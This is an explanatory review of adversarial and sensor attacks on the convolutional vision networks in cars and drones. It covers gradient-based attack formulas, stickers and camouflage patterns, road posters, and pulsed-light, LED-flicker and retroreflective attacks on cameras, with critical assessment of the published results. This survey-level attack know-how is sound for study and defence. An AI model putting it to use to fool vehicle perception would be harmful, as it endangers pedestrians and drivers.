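# Security and privacy threats from convolutional neural networks in cars and drones

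## How cars and drones use convolutional networks, and what can go wrong

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that slides small learned filters over an image or a similar grid, layer after layer, to find patterns in it. Driver-assistance systems, driverless taxis and camera drones use CNNs and newer kinds of neural network to locate the road, other vehicles, people and obstacles. A CNN learns its filters from examples, so it is accurate on scenes that resemble those examples but hard to predict on a scene that someone has arranged to mislead it. To steer around a pedestrian, a car that uses such a network also has to analyse images of that person.

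Cars and drones of this sort are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses the physical world and acts on it. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes an international definition under which the computational and physical parts together determine how the system behaves. A wrong label in a car, unlike one in a photo album, can lead to braking, which changes what the camera records next.

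### One camera frame through a car

*Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) divides driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control, joined in a feedback loop. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control makes the vehicle follow it.

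Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described much of this path for its own cars, and ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the early steps. The camera's raw readings go into memory, where an image processor cleans them by comparing successive frames and stores the picture at several sizes. The processor runs only a few hundred image lines behind the sensor, so it starts on each frame before the frame is complete. The chip then cuts out regions of interest and passes them to the networks, which combine camera, LiDAR and radar data. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and software can lay out its points as a grid seen from above, which a CNN can process much like a photograph.

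Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that outputs the objects around the car and lists of numbers describing them. A slower network that handles images and text together adds judgments about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses both networks' outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a trajectory, which a separate onboard layer checks. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the final step, control, into throttle commands for speed and spacing, steering commands for the curve of the path, and brake commands.

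Tesla's current software updates its description of the scene 18 times a second, according to TMTPost's November 2026 article *四大工程秘密* ("Four engineering secrets"). At 50 km/h, a car travels about 77 centimetres between updates.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes perception errors as spreading and growing through the later stages. This doesn't always happen, because tracking software can keep track of an object through one missed frame, readings from a second sensor can contradict the camera's, and a checking layer can reject a bad path. Only a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives and each error affects what it encounters next, can show how often those checks work.

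### What differs on a drone

A drone runs the same loop under tighter weight and power limits, since the weight of its lenses, processor and battery shortens its flight time. Qualcomm (2021) noted that some makers fitted large cameras and zoom lenses so that their drones could stay far from obstacles, which added weight without helping the drones avoid collisions. Its alternative example, the American Skydio 2, carried six navigation cameras and ran nine neural networks on board. An earlier model, the R1, had twelve navigation cameras and relied on vision alone to navigate, as IEEE Spectrum reported. A drone like that has no laser or radar readings to check against misleading camera images. In the operator manual for the later X10, Skydio (2024) tells pilots to keep every camera clean because the drone uses them to navigate.

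A drone's camera also has a different viewpoint from a camera at street level. From fifty metres up, a person appears as a head and shoulders a few pixels wide, and the image tilts whenever the drone does. A detector trained on street-level photographs has had little training on images like these.

Cars and drones differ most in what they can do when it is unclear how to proceed. A car can usually brake and stop, which is often but not always safe. A hovering drone drains its battery, and it needs a good estimate of its own position to stay in place and clear ground to land on. Landing is the drone's nearest equivalent to pulling over, but the X10 manual warns that obstacle avoidance is off during launch and landing.

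### Convolution, layers and training

Call the input grid X and a 3×3 filter W. The filter's output at row i and column j is

Y(i, j) = b + Σᵤ Σᵥ W(u, v) · X(i + u, j + v), where u and v each take the values 0, 1 and 2.

In words: lay the filter over a 3×3 window of the input, multiply each of the nine pairs of numbers, add up the products, add a constant b, and move the filter one step along. Here is a small grid with a bright patch in its upper right corner, and a filter with b = 0:

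```
input              filter         output

1  1  1  9  9
1  1  1  9  9      -1  0  1       0  24  24
1  1  1  9  9      -1  0  1       0  16  16
1  1  1  1  1      -1  0  1       0   8   8
1  1  1  1  1
```

The middle number in the top row of the output comes from a window that holds 1, 1, 9 in each of its three rows. Each row contributes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, so the total is 24. Where brightness is uniform, the positive and negative weights cancel and the output is 0. Lower down, where the bright patch ends, fewer rows contribute and the output falls to 16 and then 8. This filter responds to boundaries with dark on the left and bright on the right.

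A layer holds many filters. On a colour image, each 3×3 filter spans three channels, so it has 27 weights and a constant. A layer of 64 such filters has 1,792 numbers to learn, whatever the image size, because each filter uses the same weights at every position. After the sum, the network applies a simple non-linear step, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs form a new stack of grids, and the next layer slides its own filters over them. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to wheels, limbs or whole figures.

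An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Stacking layers widens this field, so a network with small filters can respond to an object as large as a lorry. Five 3×3 layers that move one pixel at a time give a receptive field 11 pixels wide. If each layer moves two steps at a time instead, the width grows to 63 pixels.

Training sets the weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer on labelled examples. Calculus gives the slope of L with respect to each weight w, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

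w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to shift a filter's output with small changes to the pixels. In the grid above, suppose the attacker raises or lowers each pixel under the filter by one unit, depending on the sign of its weight. Six of the nine weights are not zero, so an output of 24 drops to 18 or rises to 30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. A real network adds up far more terms over dozens of layers, which partly explains why it can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a network gets them wrong. To find such a change in a full network, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels.

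### How a detector reaches boxes, classes and scores

A detector is a network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. Its convolutional "backbone" extracts features. Further layers merge coarse and fine grids of these features so that the network can detect both a nearby bus and a distant cyclist, and a "head" turns the result into boxes.

The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". In their survey *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025, updated September 2026), Sapkota and Karkee trace YOLO to a change in how researchers set up the detection problem. Older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first proposed regions and then classified each one. The original YOLO predicted boxes and class probabilities from the image in a single pass, which suited machines that must react quickly.

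In a typical detector of this kind, the head outputs four numbers for a box and a score for each class at every position of a coarse grid. Many positions produce boxes for the same pedestrian, so software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and one is shifted 2 pixels sideways, they share 160 pixels out of 240, an overlap of 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box. Newer designs don't need the deletion step. *YOLO26* (2025), for example, describes a convolutional backbone with a head that outputs final boxes directly.

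An attacker can hide a pedestrian by pushing the detection score below the threshold, without making the pedestrian look like anything else. If the threshold is 0.5 and the pedestrian scores 0.62, lowering the score to 0.49 removes the box. Researchers call this a hiding attack. The reverse is an appearing attack, in which the system detects an object that is not there.

### Why features that find a person can also tell people apart

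Shortly before the head, the network computes an embedding of each region, which is a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists. As a simplified example, suppose each list has three numbers. The first is high for anything shaped like a person, and the others vary with clothing and build. One pedestrian gets (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and, a second later, (0.8, 0.7, 0.2). Another gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). A detector that relies mainly on the first number reports a pedestrian all three times. Across the whole lists, the distance is 0.17 between the two views of the first pedestrian, and 0.99 between the first of those views and the second pedestrian.

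Real detectors may carry such extra information because they must recognise people in long and short coats, from the front and the side, and they do so by responding to those varied details. The training loss doesn't require the network to erase or preserve the differences between pedestrians, so how well a given detector's features separate individuals has to be measured.

Current driving systems offer hints about how much visual detail is kept in the features a network computes for driving, though these networks may not be CNNs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* infers from a 2024 Waymo research paper that the company's cars describe each object with a learned vector, which for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. Since November 2026, TMTPost explains, a single vision encoder in Tesla's system has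 fed both the model that drives the car and a second model that redraws the street on the dashboard screen, down to the coloured lights on roadside trees. The driving features evidently contain a good deal of information about appearance. They may contain less than the picture suggests, because the second model starts from its own previous image and can fill in plausible detail, and the lettering on signs drifts and warps as the car approaches.

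Some drones are designed to follow a specific person, which requires distinguishing that person from everyone else in view. The Skydio R1 did this while avoiding obstacles. Re-identification, which means recognizing that two recordings show the same person or vehicle, is a small extension of this ability.

### Where CNNs stand in 2026

Developers now use transformers as well as convolutional networks. A transformer relates all parts of its input to one another through a mechanism called attention, so distant regions of an image can influence each other within a single layer. Waymo's timeline, as ServeTheHome reported it, runs from deep convolutional networks in 2013 through transformers to a foundation model (one large network used for many tasks) by 2024. Understanding AI describes Waymo, Tesla and Wayve as all moving toward transformers and end-to-end training.

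In end-to-end training, corrections flow from the driving output back through the whole system. Tesla's software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati. Training a system this way does not determine which layers it uses. Qayyum and colleagues cite early end-to-end systems in which a CNN learned to steer directly from images.

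Companies publish little about the networks in commercial cars. Waymo says what its camera, radar and fusion backbones do, but not what types of layers they use, and Tesla has not published the internal structure of its encoder. The clearest case is openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to ordinary cars. Its developer, comma, switched from EfficientNets, which are CNNs, to FastViT, which combines convolution and attention. *openpilot 0.11*, the release notes for a 2026 version, describes a FastViT paired with a small transformer that chooses the driving actions. The FastViT also outputs lane lines, which are used only for display, and an estimate of the car ahead, which the system keeps as a fallback. An attack that bends the displayed lane lines would therefore not necessarily move the car.

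CNNs remain strongest where computing power is scarce. Sapkota and Karkee report that in YOLO27, the newest release they cover, the two small detectors are CNNs, while the two larger ones use a transformer to produce their boxes, and the largest also adds attention to its backbone. In preliminary results, accuracy on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, rises from 42.3 for the smallest model to 60.4 for the largest, and processing time rises from 0.62 to 2.32 milliseconds. Those times come from a workstation graphics card far more powerful than any hardware a small drone can carry. Sapkota and Karkee expect compact models to keep benefiting from convolution when memory, delay and energy are tightly limited. Most drones and many cheaper driver-assistance units have these limits.

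Switching to transformers does not remove the security problem. Li and colleagues point out that newer systems often share one large vision encoder, so a weakness in it affects everything built on it. But convolutional networks and transformers can fail in different ways, so an attack measured on one is only indirect evidence about the other. The following sections therefore note when a result comes from a transformer, a hybrid or an undisclosed design.

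### The network as a target and as a source of privacy harm

Security engineers sort damage into loss of integrity (the system gives wrong results), availability (it stops working when needed) and confidentiality (it reveals private information). For safety, the network in a car or drone is a target, and the losses that matter are those of integrity and availability. For example, the network might miss a pedestrian or detect an obstacle that isn't there, or the camera feed might fail at speed.

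Convolutional networks in cars and drones can harm privacy in two ways. First, a network can recognise the face, gait or number plate of a bystander (a person who neither owns nor uses the vehicle) recorded by a passing car. This harm requires no attacker and gets worse as the network's perception improves. Second, a network can reveal information about the recordings used to train it, because its weights and outputs can carry traces of them.

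Gupta and Passerone group attacks by whether they target a system's inputs, model or data, and they judge each attack by the access it requires instead of assuming the attacker can do everything. The attacks below are grouped in the same way.

| What the attacker touches | Access | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Line of sight; a printed adversarial patch may be enough | A real object goes undetected, or a false one appears |
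| The sensor | A laser aimed at a LiDAR, or radio equipment aimed at a radar | False or missing measurements |
| Training data | A way into the data pipeline | A backdoor: planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Hardware and stored weights | Privileged access, or long physical closeness to the device | Altered behaviour, or theft of the network through its timing or power use |
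| Outputs | Repeated queries | A working copy of the network, or membership inference: working out whether a given record was in the training data |

The attacks in these rows differ considerably in difficulty and reach. A printed pattern is cheap and anyone can put up copies elsewhere, but each copy affects only the vehicles that pass it. Tampering with a model is harder to start, but Gupta and Passerone note that the result can affect many vehicles.

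Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. Qayyum and colleagues use steering as an example. If f(x) is the steering angle that a network computes from an image x, and y is the correct angle, the attacker looks for a slightly altered image x′ that makes f(x′) as far as possible from y. The attacker can use the weights to compute which pixels to change.

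In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. The attacker may query the system repeatedly and observe its confidence scores, or only its final decisions. Alternatively, the attacker may design the attack on a different network and rely on transfer, which occurs when an attack designed on one network also works on another. Transfer is plausible because networks with similar training data tend to learn similar features. It is most worrying where a manufacturer builds on a public detector, since anyone can download a network closely related to the target.

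Published studies tend to test attacks under easier conditions than an attacker would face on the road. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception that Li and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights, and 15 alter pixel values digitally. Someone at the roadside seldom has a commercial car's weights and can almost never change its camera images directly, so a high success rate in such a study is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of how often the attack would work in traffic.

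## Stickers, patches and painted surfaces that mislead the network

A camera image has so many pixels that changes too faint to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in a network's output. An attacker at the roadside can't edit those pixels, so they must place a pattern in the scene that still works from many distances and in changing light. Researchers began with altered image files, moved on to stickers on stop signs, and by 2026 were testing road posters and paint schemes for whole cars.

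### Why small changes add up

The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of its inputs. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.001. An attacker changes every input by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, as in the 3×3 filter example, so the total shift is

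ε · m · n = 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5,

where ε is the change per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.01 is about two and a half levels. With random directions and weights of equal size, the score would typically move by only 0.004.

Many detectors turn a raw score s into a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The pedestrian in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.62, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.49. Subtracting 1.5 from that score lowers the confidence to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5.

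Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and turned it into an attack on deep networks. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the slope of the loss L with respect to that pixel can take the weight's place. Their fast gradient sign method is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the list of slopes, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. One such step was enough to make a convolutional network misclassify 87% of a set of small photographs, and it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97%.

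Kurakin and colleagues later extended the method to repeated steps, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The iterated form is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y))),

where α is a step smaller than ε, and "clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid brightness range. The attacker recomputes the slopes after each step, so the attack can follow a loss that curves. To obtain one particular wrong answer, the attacker puts that answer in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

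### Why trained networks are vulnerable

Researchers first attributed this vulnerability to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little averaging across models and too little regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely). Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are built from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train but let small changes to the input add up. As evidence, they noted that purely linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and that changing the input in a single straight step often defeats a deep network.

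*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind this argument. Networks built from piecewise-linear parts divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. The paper found that an image and its altered copy lay in different regions, whereas the linear explanation, taken strictly, would put them in the same one. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The one-step attack still works, possibly because the slope of the output keeps roughly the same direction across many of these boundaries.

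Another explanation is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) slightly altered training images so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled the images with the network's wrong answers. The images looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore contain faint patterns that carry real information about the classes, even though people don't use it. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using such patterns, and an attacker can alter them without changing what a person would recognise.

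The two explanations are compatible, since one is about how a network combines evidence and the other is about what it uses as evidence. Neither is generally accepted, as Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception*. If the data are the main cause, a carmaker that replaces a CNN with a transformer and trains it on the same images should expect much of the weakness to remain.

### Making a pattern survive the camera

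Changes of two or three brightness levels rarely survive printing and photography. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier experiments in which minor shifts of viewpoint were often enough to undo an attack. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, is to optimise one pattern over many simulated views at once. The attacker looks for the altered surface x′ that maximises

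E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

- x is the original surface, such as the colouring of a sign or a toy.
- t is one viewing condition, a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, and t(x′) is the picture a camera would take under it.
- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to y*, the wrong class the attacker wants.
- E is the average over the whole range of conditions, which the attacker chooses in advance.
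- d measures how different the altered surface looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern.

The logarithm favours patterns that work fairly well in every view over patterns that work very well in most views but fail in others. Suppose one pattern reaches a probability of 0.99 in three views and 0.01 in a fourth, while another reaches 0.6 in all four. The first has the higher average probability, 0.745, but its average logarithm is −1.16, against −0.51 for the second, so the method ranks the second higher. To improve a pattern, the computer renders a batch of random views, calculates the slope for each and moves the pattern along the average slope.

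Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle coloured to make a classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and labelled it a turtle in only two. With a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs.

They also found that a change generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions. A car approaches a sign along a fairly predictable line, whereas a drone can view a person from almost any side and height. Patterns aimed at drones, such as the printed umbrella discussed in the section on drones, therefore have to work from more angles.

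### Stop signs, 2017 and 2018

The best-known road experiment used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, RP2, which optimises the stickers over real photographs and simulated views and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The team attacked two small CNNs that it had trained to classify signs, one of which had only three convolutional layers and classified 17 kinds of American sign.

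The team filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and tested every tenth frame. The smaller network labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of those frames. Against the other network, trained mainly on German signs, the attack worked in 87.5%. For both figures, a person cropped each frame to the sign before the network classified it, a step that no car would have. With partly random cropping, the networks gave the intended wrong label an average of 70% and 60% of the time.

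A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, so a detector is a more realistic target than a classifier. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The detector can propose several regions that cover the same sign, so the pattern had to produce a wrong answer in all of them. The attack changed only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering alone.

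In a road test, researchers placed a printed stop sign beside an ordinary one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph, recording with a phone on the windscreen. One of the printed signs was designed to be detected as a person. In 405 frames, the detector identified it as a stop sign once and as a person 190 times, and detected nothing there in the other 214. It detected the ordinary sign in every frame. The printed pattern was conspicuous, and a fainter version was less effective in indoor tests, where it was detected as a person in 13% of positions, compared with 87% for the strong one.

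In both studies, a network processed the video but no car acted on the result, unlike in the later tests on commercial cars.

### From signs to road surfaces and whole cars

Newer attacks are designed to be less noticeable or to fool the three-dimensional detectors that driving systems now use. Ji and colleagues confine the pattern to a thin ring around a sign's edge, leaving its symbol clear. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole car in camouflage. Both attacks make the network misread or miss a real object. Other papers use images on the road for appearing attacks, which make the network detect an object that isn't there. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) uses anamorphic images, which look stretched on the ground but look like a solid object from one viewpoint. *Invisible Triggers,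 Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses posters that resemble worn asphalt.

| Attack | Target network | Test setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring around a sign (TSEP-Attack) | Four CNN sign classifiers | Digital | 80–92% at best |
| | GTSRB-CNN, the network used to design the ring | Printed on A4 | 78% |
| Anamorphic road image (PHANTOM) | YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet | Simulator | Over 90% in the best conditions |
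| Road poster (AdvRoad) | Six versions of BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer | Digital | 37–63% |
| | A detector trained for the test camera | Printed | 20–49% |
| Car camouflage (BEVCA) | BEVFormer-base, the network used to design the paint | Printed, full-size car | 50% |
| | BEVFormer-small and two versions of BEVDet | Printed, full-size car | 42–64% |

The rates in the table measure different things, so a higher rate does not mean a more dangerous attack. Ji and colleagues photographed their A4 prints with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away and cropped the pictures before classifying them. A sheet of A4 is 21 centimetres wide, so this is equivalent to viewing a 76-centimetre stop sign from at most about five and a half metres. Success already fell with distance within that range, and a car needs to recognise a stop sign from much farther away. The ring is discreet because it leaves the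 centre of the sign untouched, but the centre carries the sign's meaning and the network can still use it.

The anamorphic images have been tested only in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they began to work once the car came within about 10 metres. Rain weakened them, and RetinaNet resisted them at most distances. They would also have to be large. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, an illusion one metre high that appears to stand 8 metres ahead needs a painting that runs 16 metres along the road and is three times as wide at its far end as at its near end. Shuvo and Hossain suggest that people would mistake such an image for ordinary road markings, which is hard to believe of a distorted picture of a car that large.

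A picture of a car can trigger a car detector without any adversarial optimisation. Besides their own optimised posters, Wang and colleagues placed ordinary photographs of vehicles flat on the road in the test images as a control. They tested bird's-eye-view detectors, which merge the pictures from several cameras into one map of the surroundings seen from above and place 3D boxes on it. Optimisation added a lot against some networks and little against others. Against one version of BEVDet4D, the photographs produced a false object in 45.1% of attempts and the optimised posters in 49.1%. Against one version of BEVFormer, the rates were 6.3% for the photographs and 44.5% for the posters. Rates for posters of random noise were between 1.4% and 8%.

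Two choices make the posters' digital test results look stronger than a roadside attack would be. The researchers counted any box with a confidence above 0.1 as a success if its centre fell within two metres of the poster's. With a limit of half a metre, the success rate dropped to between 8% and 29%. They also tuned each poster to the scene where they tested it. Without that tuning, the success rate against one version of BEVDet fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

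For the physical test, the team trained a detector for its own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric. The poster produced a false object in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. An earlier poster with a conspicuous abstract pattern had reached 91% against BEVDet in digital tests, so blending into the road made the poster less effective. In the digital tests, all three detector families were 2 to 10 percentage points less vulnerable with a transformer as the image backbone than with a CNN, but all could still be fooled.

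Lyu and colleagues attacked the bird's-eye map. In a simulator, they recorded the same scenes with and without the target car, then optimised its paint to make the two maps match around the car's position. The car affects only about 3% of the map, so when they compared whole maps, changes elsewhere obscured the useful signal. BEVFormer-base then detected the painted car almost as well as a normal one, with an average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.612 against 0.618. Comparing only the area around the car lowered the score to 0.191.

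They then printed the design, wrapped a full-size Audi in it and photographed the car from a rig of six cameras. About half of the detections that succeeded with normal paint failed with the camouflage. But a detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 0.5, so a badly placed box counted as a miss even though it would still give a planner an obstacle to avoid. The design also fits one car's shape, so an attacker would have to optimise it again for another type of vehicle.

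### Networks that output a steering angle

The success rate of an attack on a network that outputs a steering angle depends on how large an error the researchers count as a success. A classifier's answer changes only when a score crosses a boundary, but even a small change in a steering network's output turns the wheels.

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng et al., 2020) tested five attacks on three CNN driving models and found the models highly vulnerable, much like classifiers. The attacks altered stored images, and the effect on a moving car depends on how long the steering error lasts. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 50 km/h with its front wheels one degree off, drifts about 62 centimetres from its intended line in one second. If the steering updates 18 times a second and only one update is wrong, the car shifts sideways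 by about 2 millimetres during that update, and later outputs can correct it. To cause a lasting error, a pattern on the road would have to keep misleading the network as the pattern's apparent size and position changed from frame to frame. Many steering networks of that period judged each image on its own, whereas current end-to-end systems combine several cameras with earlier frames.

### When attacks transfer

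The linear example also shows why an attack designed on one network can transfer to another. Suppose a second network has weights of the same size as the first, and the signs of the two agree for a share p of the inputs. A pattern made for the first network then shifts the second network's score by

ε · m · n · (2p − 1).

If the signs agree for 60% of the inputs, the shift is 0.3 instead of 1.5, which is still far more than random changes would produce. If they agree for only 50%, the rate expected by chance, the expected effect is zero. Similar training data makes some agreement likely, but differences in layers, image sizes and training methods limit it.

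The 2018 stop signs mostly failed to fool other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested their indoor photographs of the signs on seven other detectors trained on the same everyday images. For the sign designed only to avoid detection as a stop sign, six of the seven still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. The sign designed to register as a person did better. One close relative of the original detector found a stop sign in only one of 15 photographs, though another relative found it in all 15. Chen and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation fits a pattern too closely to one network's peculiarities.

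An attack can also transfer in only one direction. In digital tests by Ji and colleagues, rings designed on the small network GTSRB-CNN also worked well against three larger CNNs, but rings designed on those three had little effect on GTSRB-CNN. When the team printed the rings that transferred best, the success rate fell from 78.3% on the original network to between 43.3% and 51.7% on the others.

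Attacking something that the networks have in common can improve transfer. Lyu and colleagues optimised one paint design against BEVFormer-base's final detection scores and another against its bird's-eye map, then tested both on BEVFormer-small. The score-based design reduced average precision from 0.721 with normal paint to 0.683, while the map-based design reduced it to 0.285. The map-based paint also disrupted networks that label areas of the road instead of drawing boxes. However, BEVFormer-small is closely related to BEVFormer-base, so transfer between them is a fairly easy case.

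The physical test also included BEVDet, a detector less closely related to the network used to design the paint. One version of BEVDet missed the camouflaged car in 64.4% of cases, more than that network did. This may reflect a general weakness against unusual paintwork rather than unusually good transfer of the pattern, because an older camouflage, made for ordinary two-dimensional detectors, also had its best result on that version, at 42.8%.

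Pictures of real objects avoid much of the problem of transferring an attack between networks, because every car detector has to respond to something that looks like a car. Shuvo and Hossain tuned only the size and viewing distance of their road images, using the old detector YOLOv2, and the images still worked on four other detectors. But people can recognise the pictures too. An attacker who uses a subtle pattern against a commercial car can't calculate in advance how closely the car's network will agree with the one used to design the pattern, and would have to test it on a car with the same hardware and software version.

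## Attacks on cameras, LiDAR and the fusion of their data

Cameras and LiDAR sensors process their data before a network receives it. A camera may merge several exposures, read its rows one after another or stretch the contrast, and a LiDAR converts the delay of each echo into a distance. Each step relies on an assumption about the scene, such as steady lighting. An attacker who breaks that assumption can corrupt the data without knowing the network's weights, and the same attack may work on cars that have different networks but similar sensors. For LED stripes and retroreflective patches, however, the attacker still has to optimise the pattern against a sign-recognition network.

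### Pulsed light against merged exposures

A single exposure can rarely capture both a bright sky and a dark road. Many cameras therefore take short, medium and long exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). In one sensor design, the exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Merging software can compare them by dividing each reading by its exposure time. If a patch of road delivers 2 units of light per millisecond, the readings are 1.6, 12.5 and 100, and all three give a brightness of 2. If a flash adds 100 units during the long exposure only, that exposure gives a brightness of 4 while the others still give 2, and the software has to merge inconsistent values.

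Domeke, Kühr and colleagues aimed a pulsing 2-watt light at seven cameras from 2 metres away in dim conditions (*Lights, Camera, Attack*, 2026). The attack requires a line of sight to the camera, but no access to it or exact synchronisation with it. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched strength, compared with 33.7% of frames on a Wyze security camera. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures.

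The comparison with steady light exaggerates the darkening, because steady light brightens a dim scene. The Wyze camera's median brightness was 9.0 under attack, 68.2 under steady light and 11.2 with no added light, so the pulses made the picture only slightly darker than it would have been without them. The merging of exposures does not fully explain the darkening, since a camera that took single exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames.

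Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter amid glare. Openpilot's screen normally showed a red blocked path when an object stood ahead, but it showed no path under the pulsing light. They did not observe the software's internal decisions, so the missing path is not enough to determine what a moving car would have done.

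In the simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8% in daylight. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.72 seconds, so a fixed roadside light has little time to affect it.

### LED flicker and rolling shutters

Most digital cameras, including many in cars, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a camera with 1,088 rows. Each row starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the one above it, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. If each row's exposure lasts one millisecond, a one-millisecond flash brightens a band of about 67 rows. A coloured LED that flickers quickly enough therefore puts stripes across the image, while a person sees steady light.

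GhostStripe shines flickering LEDs on a road sign, which produces stripes in the camera's picture. The stripes drift unless the flicker matches the camera's frame rate, and the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches. A roadside LiDAR rangefinder therefore tracks the car, and a controller adjusts the flicker. This version needs no access to the car, but the attacker can't choose which wrong label the network gives the sign. In a second version the attacker can choose, because a sensor clamped to the camera's power wire detects the start of each frame. Someone would have to fit the sensor beforehand, for example during a repair.

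In a daytime road test, a car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, with the sign in view from 32 to 10 metres away. The roadside version of the attack made the classifier misread the sign in an average of 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew its weights, and in 73.4% when they could only query it. With the sensor on the power wire, the classifier read the stop sign as the intended "priority road" sign in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames, respectively.

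The attack targeted an eight-layer CNN that the team had trained, not a carmaker's system. The attackers had to know the camera's focal length, resolution and frame rate, and their outdoor set-up used 30 LED units. Success also varied by sign, and in a further comparison the roadside version with query-only access never changed the reading of a yield sign.

### Patches that act under headlights

Retroreflective sheeting, the material that makes road signs bright at night, sends light back towards its source. A car's camera sits close enough to the headlights to receive much of that light. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) used patches of this material that match a sign's colour by day but change the sign's appearance under headlights. The attacker has to reach the sign once to attach the patch and needs no equipment there afterwards. The sheeting costs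 between $80 and $724 per square metre.

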